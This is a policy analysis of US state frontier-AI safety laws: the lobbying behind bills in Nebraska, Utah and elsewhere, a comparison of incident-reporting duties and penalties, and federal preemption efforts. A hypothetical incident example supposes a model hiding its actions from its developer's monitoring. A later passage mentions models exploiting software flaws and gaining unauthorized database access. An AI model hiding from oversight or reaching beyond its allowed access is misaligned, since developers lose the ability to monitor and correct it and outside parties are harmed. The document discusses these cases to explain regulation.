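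Neither group denies influencing the text, though. Encode's Adam Billen told the Examiner that it had worked with people in Utah "to help craft smart policy". TechBuzz News (2026) reported that the Secure AI Project "helped shape the legislation", and published the group's one-page summary of the bill. Fiefia's announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, included endorsements from both groups.

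The sponsors have said less about where their bills came from. Fiefia did not respond to the Examiner, and neither he nor Senator Tanya Storer of Nebraska seems to have said publicly who drafted the text. Model Republic, a newsletter sympathetic to the Utah bill, wrote in *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* that Fiefia modeled it on SB 53. At her committee hearing, Storer said that Nebraska had "an opportunity to lead", and the Nebraska Legislature's report of the hearing mentions no other state's law. Storer is a Republican, which gives her an obvious reason not to publicize that her bill comes from California.

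The bill itself refers to similar laws in other states, and would have Nebraska's attorney general consider their thresholds when updating definitions. This power to update definitions may be another sign of the Secure AI Project's influence. In its letter supporting SB 53, the group praised a similar power for California's attorney general, but the enacted law only lets California's Department of Technology recommend changes. Nebraska's drafters may have had a simpler reason for giving the power to the attorney general, such as not wanting to involve a second agency.

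### What the timing can prove

The Examiner emphasizes that bills appeared days after the groups hired lobbyists or gave money. But all three legislatures begin their sessions in January, when lobbyists tend to register and legislators file most of their bills, so the two would fall close together even if they were unrelated.

The short gaps also make it less likely that the January hiring or donation produced the bills. LB 1083 is a long bill that amends existing Nebraska law and adapts another state's statute. Lobbyists hired in early January are unlikely to have persuaded a senator, produced the text and taken it through legal drafting by January 15. That work probably happened in 2025. Doris's registration in Utah that October is therefore more informative than anything from January, because it shows the Secure AI Project was in the state three months before the Utah bill appeared.

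Encode's donation is similarly ambiguous. The group might have paid Fiefia to introduce a bill, or helped a candidate who had already agreed to introduce one. The second explanation seems more likely because the bill's text is dated five days after the check. The donation could still have encouraged him to keep going when the White House objected.

A better test would include the states where no similar bill appeared. The groups' presence would predict a great deal if such bills appeared only in states where the groups hired lobbyists, but little if they hired lobbyists in ten states and bills appeared in only three. No published study has made this comparison for the frontier bills. Drafting files and emails between legislators and the groups would be better evidence still, because they could show who contacted whom first.

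No published account connects either group to Massachusetts's S 2630, and the bill lacks the improvements that Nebraska and Utah share. Its copying errors also suggest that someone there worked directly from California's statute. But the second template may not have existed in October 2025, so its absence from Massachusetts doesn't prove that the groups weren't involved.

### Opponents also work across states

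Trade associations also followed the bills from state to state. The California analysis lists eight organizations opposed to SB 53, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). No AI developer is listed under its own name. TechNet later opposed the audit in Illinois, and CCIA opposed LB 1083 in Nebraska.

Opponents, unlike the bills' supporters, didn't need to persuade anyone to introduce a bill. Companies could instead back a milder one, as Google did in Nebraska on the day of LB 1083's hearing, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots*.

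### Campaign money and the sponsors

The largest sums went into elections, mostly for Congress. Leading the Future, the super PAC that advertised against New York's Alex Bores, backs candidates who favor a national AI framework and lighter regulation. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money directly to candidates.) On June 22, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reported that it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million. Two days later, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) put the total raised at over $100 million. Either figure far exceeds what Encode and the Secure AI Project reportedly spent on lobbying in Nebraska.

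A rival group, Public First, supports candidates who want safety rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February, according to Deseret News (2026).

Two sponsors of frontier bills faced primary voters in June, with different results. Bores, the top target of Leading the Future, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supports a moratorium on building data centers, so the group's spending did not replace a supporter of AI regulation with an opponent. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the group's attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an interested party, and Bores might have gained support anyway as voters got to know him.

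In Utah, Fiefia defeated an incumbent state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary. Fiefia had made AI regulation a centerpiece of his campaign, Riccardi (2026) reported in *Election 2026 Artificial Intelligence*, and he attacked the money that technology companies and their allies were spending on elections. His win is good evidence that defying the White House on AI did not ruin him, but weaker evidence that voters rewarded him for it, because the president of the Utah Senate and another prominent Republican legislator also lost their primaries that night. McCay blamed voters' mood on high prices for gas, food and housing, according to the Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

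Leading the Future did better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). That could worry a Republican considering a frontier bill. In July the group still had $31 million in reserve, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

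The known sponsors did not back down. Fiefia promised to continue his AI work in the state Senate. After her bill failed, Storer proposed a study of AI risks to public safety, and eight other senators joined her, according to the Nebraska Legislature. But these sponsors had already taken a public position. Legislators who considered a bill and decided against it would not appear in the record, so the money could have deterred more people than it seems.

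### Which mechanisms the record supports

Coincidence is the easiest explanation to reject, because the states define a model weight in the same 22 words. States with similar politics might separately decide to regulate frontier AI, but they would not separately choose identical wording. Shared traits may still help explain which states enacted the text once they had it.

The interest-group explanation has the best support in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. Two co-sponsors of California's law supplied lobbyists in all three states, and the three states' bills share wording that no state had enacted. The groups have confirmed that they helped in Utah. They very likely also supplied the common draft, though no public document names its author. This resembles ALEC's role in spreading "stand your ground" laws, except that these groups had also co-sponsored the first state's law.

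Simple imitation fits Massachusetts best. The committee's text appeared nine days after Newsom signed SB 53, before anyone could know how the law would work, and it kept California's terms and computing cluster. The cluster may have had local appeal, since Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) presented a permanent computing board as the proposal's main purpose. New York's rewritten act is an equally close copy, but the available record isn't enough to separate imitation from lobbying there, because Hochul wanted a shared benchmark with California and the technology industry wanted a lighter law.

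Learning played a smaller part. No legislature waited for results from California. The drafters of the second template corrected the rule on stolen weights, but they were responding to arguments about the law's text, not to experience with it. In Nebraska, Storer's proposed study of what other states and Congress have done would come after the copied bill had already failed.

The evidence for the market route comes mainly from Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic, both already bound by California's rules, endorsed SB 315. This route does not explain the Republican states' bills, which no large developer is known to have promoted. Economic competition has the least evidence, since nobody proposed these bills to attract AI companies or to keep them from leaving. Storer did assure her committee that LB 1083 would not stifle start-ups, but she was defending the bill against an objection.

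Coercion appears in the record only as White House pressure against the bills. No higher government pushed any state to adopt one.

The record does not show whether Fiefia, Storer and the Tennessee sponsors would have introduced frontier bills without outside help. Nebraska and Utah had few people who could have written one, so the outside groups probably affected at least the timing and content. The groups helped get bills introduced in three Republican states, but none of those states enacted the frontier duties. In Illinois, a bill the groups supported became law, but the largest developers supported it too.

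## How far the enacted laws differ, and what the differences cost

From January 2027, a large frontier developer that sells its models nationwide will have to comply with laws in California, New York and Illinois. The laws define a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in nearly identical wording. They differ on deadlines, paperwork and whether an outsider checks the company's compliance.

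The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's S 8828 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois entries on fees, penalties and local law come from the General Assembly's text of the version the Senate passed in May. That version matches descriptions of the signed act by Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine on penalties and local law.

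| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models with a link to New York; exempts academic research | Same as California |
| Framework | Ten matters | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten |
| Transparency report | At each major release | At each major release | At each major release; risk summaries must be machine-readable |
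| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Registration and fees | None | Statement every two years; share of the office's costs | Statement every year; share of the agency's costs |
| Yearly audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff; internal channel | No section | Protects safety staff; internal channel; protects any employee who reports a violation |
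| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
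| Local law | Overrides local rules since 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | No provision | Only the state may regulate frontier models |

Only the attorney general can seek the penalties in the table, in all three states.

Unlike New York's law, California's isn't limited to models with a link to the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that California's law may therefore apply to developers based elsewhere. The difference rarely matters for companies that sell the same model everywhere, but it could matter if a company uses a model only internally, in a state other than New York.

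### Audits in New York, start dates in Illinois

New York does not require an audit, though some published accounts say it does. The New York State Senate lists ten sections in the codified act, and none is about audits. A developer must disclose how it uses outside evaluators, but it need not let anyone check its compliance.

The confusion probably comes from the bill's first print, which included a yearly audit that DWT's December 2025 summary still mentioned. The one-time audit that WTOP reported isn't in the text either.

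New York's new office can write rules, and the act lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information after an incident. The office would have to read that language very broadly to make a company hire an outside auditor.

Illinois delays only the framework and audit duties until January 1, 2028. Transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, disclosure statements and the ban on misleading statements begin a year earlier. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* said most operational requirements would start by 2028, which makes the delay sound broader than it is.

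In 2027, Illinois will require large developers' transparency reports to summarize the risk assessments made under their frameworks, but it will not require the frameworks themselves until a year later. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires a framework and New York will start requiring one on the same day that the Illinois reports begin.

The Illinois act requires a company to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may have to wait until 2029 to read the first report. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The attorney general and the emergency management agency also receive only a redacted copy.

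The audit covers only the section of the act on the framework, the transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements, not the sections on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. An auditor would therefore check whether a company followed the steps in its framework for handling an incident, but not necessarily whether it reported the incident to the state.

### An incident on a Monday morning

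Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue sells a frontier model in all three states and also uses it internally. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, its engineers find that the model, outside any test, has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt, but all three laws count this kind of deception as a critical safety incident.

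| Deadline | Who must hear about it | When this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, February 2, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police | If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Always |
| Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Always |
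| Tuesday, February 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Always |

The Tuesday warning is due within 24 hours in all three states, and one call to an authority with jurisdiction over the danger might satisfy all of them. In New York, however, the warning is required in addition to the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the office's website.

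The report can be short. New York and Illinois require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company that learns more later may file an amended report. It could write a single page by the New York and Illinois deadline and send the same page to California, twelve days before California's deadline.

It is harder to tell when the reporting period starts. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If the engineers had strong evidence on Monday but finished their investigation on Wednesday, the report would still be due on Thursday. In California, the period starts at discovery, and the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on Wednesday. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* therefore advises companies to record when they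 learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when they decided whether to report.

The 72 hours also include weekends. If the engineers had found the problem at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the reports to New York and Illinois would have been due at 6 p.m. on Monday.

If the company tells nobody, it could owe up to $1 million in each state for first violations, or $3 million in total, which is 0.15% of its annual revenue. If it had broken the New York and Illinois laws before, the total could reach $7 million, or 0.35%. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $7 million would be 1.4%.

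One event can involve several violations. From 2028, a company that hid an incident, broke its own framework and misled the public about it could face penalties for three violations in each state. If courts applied the higher maximum to the second and third violations in New York and Illinois, the total would be $17 million, or 0.85% of this company's revenue. These figures are maximums, and the actual penalty depends on severity.

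The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed a $30 million fine for a repeat violation, which would have been 1.5% of this company's revenue in New York alone. The enacted fines are too small to deter a company that expects to earn far more by not reporting an incident. A lawsuit by an attorney general could still harm the company more than the fine would, by making the incident public.

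### What one strict procedure can cover

A company can remove most of the differences by following the strictest rule everywhere:

- It reports incidents to every state within 72 hours.
- It writes its framework in the detail that New York requires.
- It publishes the risk summaries in its transparency reports in a machine-readable format, as Illinois requires.
- It prepares its summaries of internal-use risk on New York's schedule. According to the National Law Review, the state wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, which makes the first ones due on April 30, 2027.
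- It gives safety staff everywhere the whistleblower protections that California and Illinois require.

The extra cost comes from meeting a strict rule instead of a lenient one, for example by having staff on call who can judge an incident over a weekend. The company doesn't have to do anything twice, and it would bear the same cost if New York were the only state with a law.

Other tasks must be done separately for each state. The incident in the example must be reported to four offices, because Illinois requires reports to two. New York and Illinois each require a disclosure statement before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The two statements cover nearly the same information: the company's names and offices, its major owners and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned 5% or more in the past five years. The company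 must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and it pays a share of the costs in both. The Illinois audit is the largest separate task, and nothing in the other two states would count toward it.

None of the three laws forbids what another requires, so a company can comply with all of them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the state laws an emerging patchwork, which is fair in that the duties differ. The Paypers, a trade publication, points to overlapping obligations from the start of 2027. This overlap is a nuisance, but it doesn't stop a company from offering the same product in every state.

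The three frontier laws set no rules for how a model must behave or what data it may learn from. A developer can comply with all of them without changing how it trains its model, unless its own framework commits it to a change. Kevin Frazier, the Texas scholar who wants a single national standard, describes a much more serious conflict in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He argues that a farmer can build different pens for pigs sold in California, but a developer can't train a separate model for each state. A second training run could cost a billion dollars, and laboratories can't afford fifty of them. This would be a strong objection to laws that set different rules for model behavior or training data.

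### Estimates of the cost

The figures that critics cite do not measure the cost of these laws. Frazier's billion-dollar figure is the price of a training run that none of the three states requires. The job-loss forecast for Colorado and the fiscal note on Utah's failed bill are about other legislation.

Without measurements of cost, the best guide is what the laws add to existing practice. CSIS compared state and international rules up to June 2026 and found that the same four measures for developers recurred. The state approaches that became law mirrored what the industry already did, so the shared duties probably cost the leading companies little beyond legal review. This inference is weaker for a company that crosses the $500 million threshold with no safety team, because it would have to build one.

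The fees are also hard to predict. New York and Illinois will both divide the cost of running their programs among the large developers in "pro rata" shares, but neither act defines the basis for those shares. Suppose a hypothetical state office costs $6 million a year and six companies pay for it. Equal shares would be $1 million each, or 0.05% of revenue for the company in the example. If the shares were based on revenue, that company would pay much less and a giant such as Google would pay most of the bill.

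On these assumptions, a yearly fee in one state would equal the highest fine for a first violation, which mainly shows how low the fines are.

Future changes could burden companies more than the present differences do, because companies can plan around three known laws but can't be sure the strictest requirements will stay the same. If California adopts the 48-hour deadline in Newsom's November recommendations, a company that uses one procedure everywhere will have to report faster to every state. In the example, its reports would be due on Wednesday morning. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by rule, without a vote in the legislature.

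### When another government's rules count

All three laws let a developer meet some duties by complying with a federal standard instead, once the state has designated that standard as good enough. California introduced this option, and McGuireWoods (2025) described its law as leaving room to align with possible federal rules. New York copied the option only for incident reports, and a developer that reported through a federal channel would still have to send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

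Illinois lets a federal standard replace more of its law than New York does, but sets stricter conditions. A company that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Illinois act, to the extent that it meets the standard. To qualify, the standard must require incident reports at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, and also independent audits. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore replace New York's incident reports but none of Illinois's requirements.

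In all three states, the standard can come from a law, a regulation or a guidance document. A federal agency could therefore issue a standard that the states accept, at least for incident reports, even if Congress stayed deadlocked. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then fell short of it would be breaking the state law.

None of the three laws accepts compliance with another state's law. A report that satisfies New York's law does not count in Illinois, though both states require the same facts within the same 72 hours. The laws also do not accept compliance with the European Union's rules, which Lehane had asked Newsom to allow in 2025. Legislators who want to reduce duplication could start with a shared filing system or a clause accepting another state's form, either of which would save companies work without weakening any duty.

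New York may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include California. Illinois has the strictest outside checks, but its law as written gives it the weakest power to warn other states, because the state may share reports only with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government.

### California's first year

California's law has been in force since January 2026, so its record is short. The fullest assessment is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on November 10. Its lead writer is Scott Singer. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose advice shaped SB 53, so the report is partly a review of an idea he helped propose.

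The paper judges SB 53 mainly by whether the law produces evidence. Because AI changes so quickly, legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by having companies disclose how they manage risk, so that legislators can base later laws on those disclosures.

More than a year after Newsom signed the law, basic questions about it were still open. Ziosi and colleagues ask which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports. They expect California's early answers to shape its handling of AI risks for years.

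They also say the state must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The law's definition of an incident is a large part of that problem. The dangers they describe as recently having become real include models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If a model broke into another company's database without causing death or injury, its developer would not have to report the break-in to any of the three states unless the model had also deceived the developer or done damage on a catastrophic scale.

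New York and Illinois copied this definition, so with their shorter deadlines, each state learns about the same few events sooner. A legislature that wanted more evidence about AI risks would learn more by widening the definition than by cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

California can still learn something from the summaries of internal-use risk, which companies must send even when nothing has gone wrong. The public sees neither those summaries nor the incident reports, but will get yearly totals with companies' names removed. California's totals are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

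### New York's portal and office

New York has prepared more visibly than California did. On September 21, 2026, more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, Hochul presented the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), registration starts in November and the remaining duties start on January 1, 2027.

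DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. Large developers must register by January 1, and members of the public will be able to report suspected incidents to the office. New York must publish a list of the companies that register. The list will also be useful outside the state because California and Illinois use the same thresholds, and the public has so far had to rely on estimates of how many companies meet them, such as Brookings' estimate of five to eight.

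The Paypers reported that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would deal with a company that failed to register. The act does allow the office, after notice and a hearing, to fine the company $1,000 a day and collect any fees it owes. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.02% of revenue for the developer in the example. New York will have to rely on companies wanting to stay on good terms with a regulator, or on the attorney general's larger penalties for other violations.

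On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review. Hochul has opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

It could supply some of the outside scrutiny that New York lost when legislators removed the audit. But the RAISE Act gives it no right to enter a company or see unpublished material, so it will have to rely on public documents, released models and whatever else developers agree to share. An Illinois auditor can demand every document reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, although the company may forbid copying or require the auditor to read the documents on site.

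### Who will read the filings

A handful of people should be able to read everything a state receives. If Brookings' estimate is right and companies report quarterly, each state will receive 20 to 32 summaries of internal-use risk a year. Each will also receive incident reports, which should be rare under such a narrow definition, and Illinois will receive five to eight audits.

It is hard to find officials who can judge from a company's summary whether its tests would have detected a dangerous ability and whether its safeguards match the results. Even an expert would have trouble spotting omissions, because the state often sees only the summary. Illinois will at least have an auditor's account of what the company did.

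New York began with very few specialists. In September, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act, making him DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already at work, and the state planned to hire more people in the following weeks and months. New York charges developers for the office's costs, which gives it a source of money for staff that doesn't depend on each year's budget. Illinois's fees could do the same, while California's law charges companies nothing.

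The states are recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies they oversee. California has recruited at least one of them, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report and has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports and risk summaries. But Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has gone to OpenAI.

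Three offices read much the same material, which is wasteful because each must find its own specialists. But it also makes it more likely that a worrying summary will reach someone who understands it. Whether that benefit justifies the duplication depends on how well the offices share what they learn, which the laws mostly leave to the officials who run the offices.

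## Whether Congress, the president or the courts can stop state laws

The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, which would include the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress can stop them by passing a statute, and courts can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. The president can push for a statute or a court ruling but has little power to displace a state law on his own.

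### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Preemption takes three forms:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives the example of airlines, whose prices, routes and services Congress put beyond the states' reach.
- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state rules, even rules that agree with the federal ones. The safety of nuclear power plants is a standard example.
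- Conflict preemption: a company can't obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so it has not barred state laws on the subject or regulated it so fully that states have no room to act. There is also little federal law that a state requirement to publish a safety framework could conflict with.

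### Congress and the moratorium

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to deter states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace theirs. His provision in that summer's budget bill would have taken funding from states that enforced them, according to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes preemption. In July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the provision.

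The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost. By September he was calling preemption "not at all dead". But it had already failed by the easiest route, a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate.

Supporters next tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that Republican leaders hoped to attach it to a package of bills on children's online safety.

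The framework that the White House sent to Congress that month would still let states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centers go and set rules for their own use of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). It would bar states from regulating AI development, which would affect the frontier laws. It would also bar them from penalizing developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models, but that ban wouldn't affect the frontier laws, which punish developers for their own failures to disclose.

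### A federal bill built from the states' text

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have regulated models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

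The federal duties closely resembled the state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework", and that its definition of catastrophic risk used the states' figures for deaths and damage. Its deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days or 24 hours, matched California's. In his argument for reverse federalism, Lehane predicted that Congress would more easily adopt a text that several states had passed. The draft partly supports him, since its text follows the state laws, but Congress has not yet passed it.

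In some respects the draft was stricter than any of the three state laws. Licensed auditors would have checked compliance every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. A company that hid an incident for 30 days might have owed $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Tech Times reported that critics saw little difference between federalizing them and abolishing them. Both the federal duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

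Unions and safety groups objected to the freeze. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said that state lawmakers had been a backstop while Congress stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican who supports the draft, replied that the draft would create one standard for AI development and still let states protect children.

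A single bill would have had to go through up to eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Several parts cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

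The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. It would bar "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That wording leaves most state AI laws alone but covers the main subjects of the frontier laws. If "new" means only obligations that states adopt later, the three enacted laws would survive, and the main effect would be to block California's November recommendations. If "new" means any obligation beyond the federal ones, the enacted laws could lose much of their content.

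On November 19, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico.

A federal floor requires someone to decide which law is stricter. If Congress kept the June draft's six-monthly audits and 15-day reporting deadline, Illinois's yearly audit would be weaker than the federal one, but its 72-hour deadline would be stricter. A court that compared the laws duty by duty would let Illinois keep its deadline but not its audit rule. If the court instead compared the laws as wholes, it would have to weigh faster reports against less frequent audits, and Congress would need to specify how to do that.

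### What the president ordered

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, but an executive order instructs federal agencies and can't repeal a state statute. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who has praised the White House framework, said that the authority to preempt state laws ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The lawyer Farmer explained in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* (2026) that states can keep enforcing their laws until a court blocks them.

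The table lists the order's instructions and what came of them. The list of instructions is based mainly on Mondaq's *New Executive Order Signals Federal Preemption Strategy For State Laws*, and the May entries come from the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

| Who must act | Instruction | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days | Created January 9, 2026 |
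| Commerce Department | List state AI laws that it considers "onerous" | 90 days | Stalled as of May 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny some federal broadband money to states with such laws | 90 days | No sign of withheld money by June 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | 90 days | Proposed a statement on July 1, 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list | Stalled as of May 2026 |
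| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law | None | Framework sent to Congress on March 20, 2026 |

The order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but it directs Commerce to identify laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) therefore named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as possible targets.

The same article estimates that the order affects about $21 billion in broadband funds nationwide. But Congress created the program, and a state that lost its share could argue that the president may not add conditions Congress never set. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to challenge any such punishment in court, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*.

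An FCC disclosure standard would threaten the frontier laws more directly, since it would also regulate disclosure. But an agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as telephone service and broadcasting. Opponents would argue that catastrophic-risk assessments for AI models fall outside that authority.

The FTC's proposed statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had repealed that law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC argues that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if it does, the theory fits the frontier laws badly, because they ban misleading statements and the federal law the FTC enforces also bans deceiving consumers.

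The order's exception for child safety limits what the White House advisers may recommend to Congress, as do its exceptions for data centers and states' own use of AI. But the child safety exception doesn't stop the Justice Department from suing over a state law that protects children.

A president has somewhat more power to override state laws through foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments over Holocaust-era claims. If a president agreed on AI reporting rules with other countries, the federal government might try this argument against SB 53. The December order contains no such agreement.

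### The task force's first year

Attorney General Pam Bondi gave the new AI Litigation Task Force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that were inconsistent with the president's policy. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), named interstate commerce and existing federal regulations as possible grounds for a challenge. By March the task force had filed no lawsuits, partly because under the order, the Commerce Department was expected to refer laws to it first.

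The Justice Department still went to court, joining a suit against Colorado on April 24 that was brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Brenner (2026), in *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that in August the department backed another xAI suit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people.

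A federal judge declined to block the Minnesota law on September 4, and xAI appealed. The company had waited nearly three months after the law's enactment to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A developer seeking an emergency order against SB 53 would face the same question about delay, because that law has been in force since January 2026.

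In October Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's term for advanced AI. The task force took over the group's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The old group's only job was to sue states, but the new one will also coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal organizations and companies that misuse AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

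On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge AI companies' compliance programs. The announcement does not mention state AI laws. Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the task force, encouraged companies to "welcome independent testing", which many supporters of the frontier laws also want.

### Colorado's law changed before any ruling

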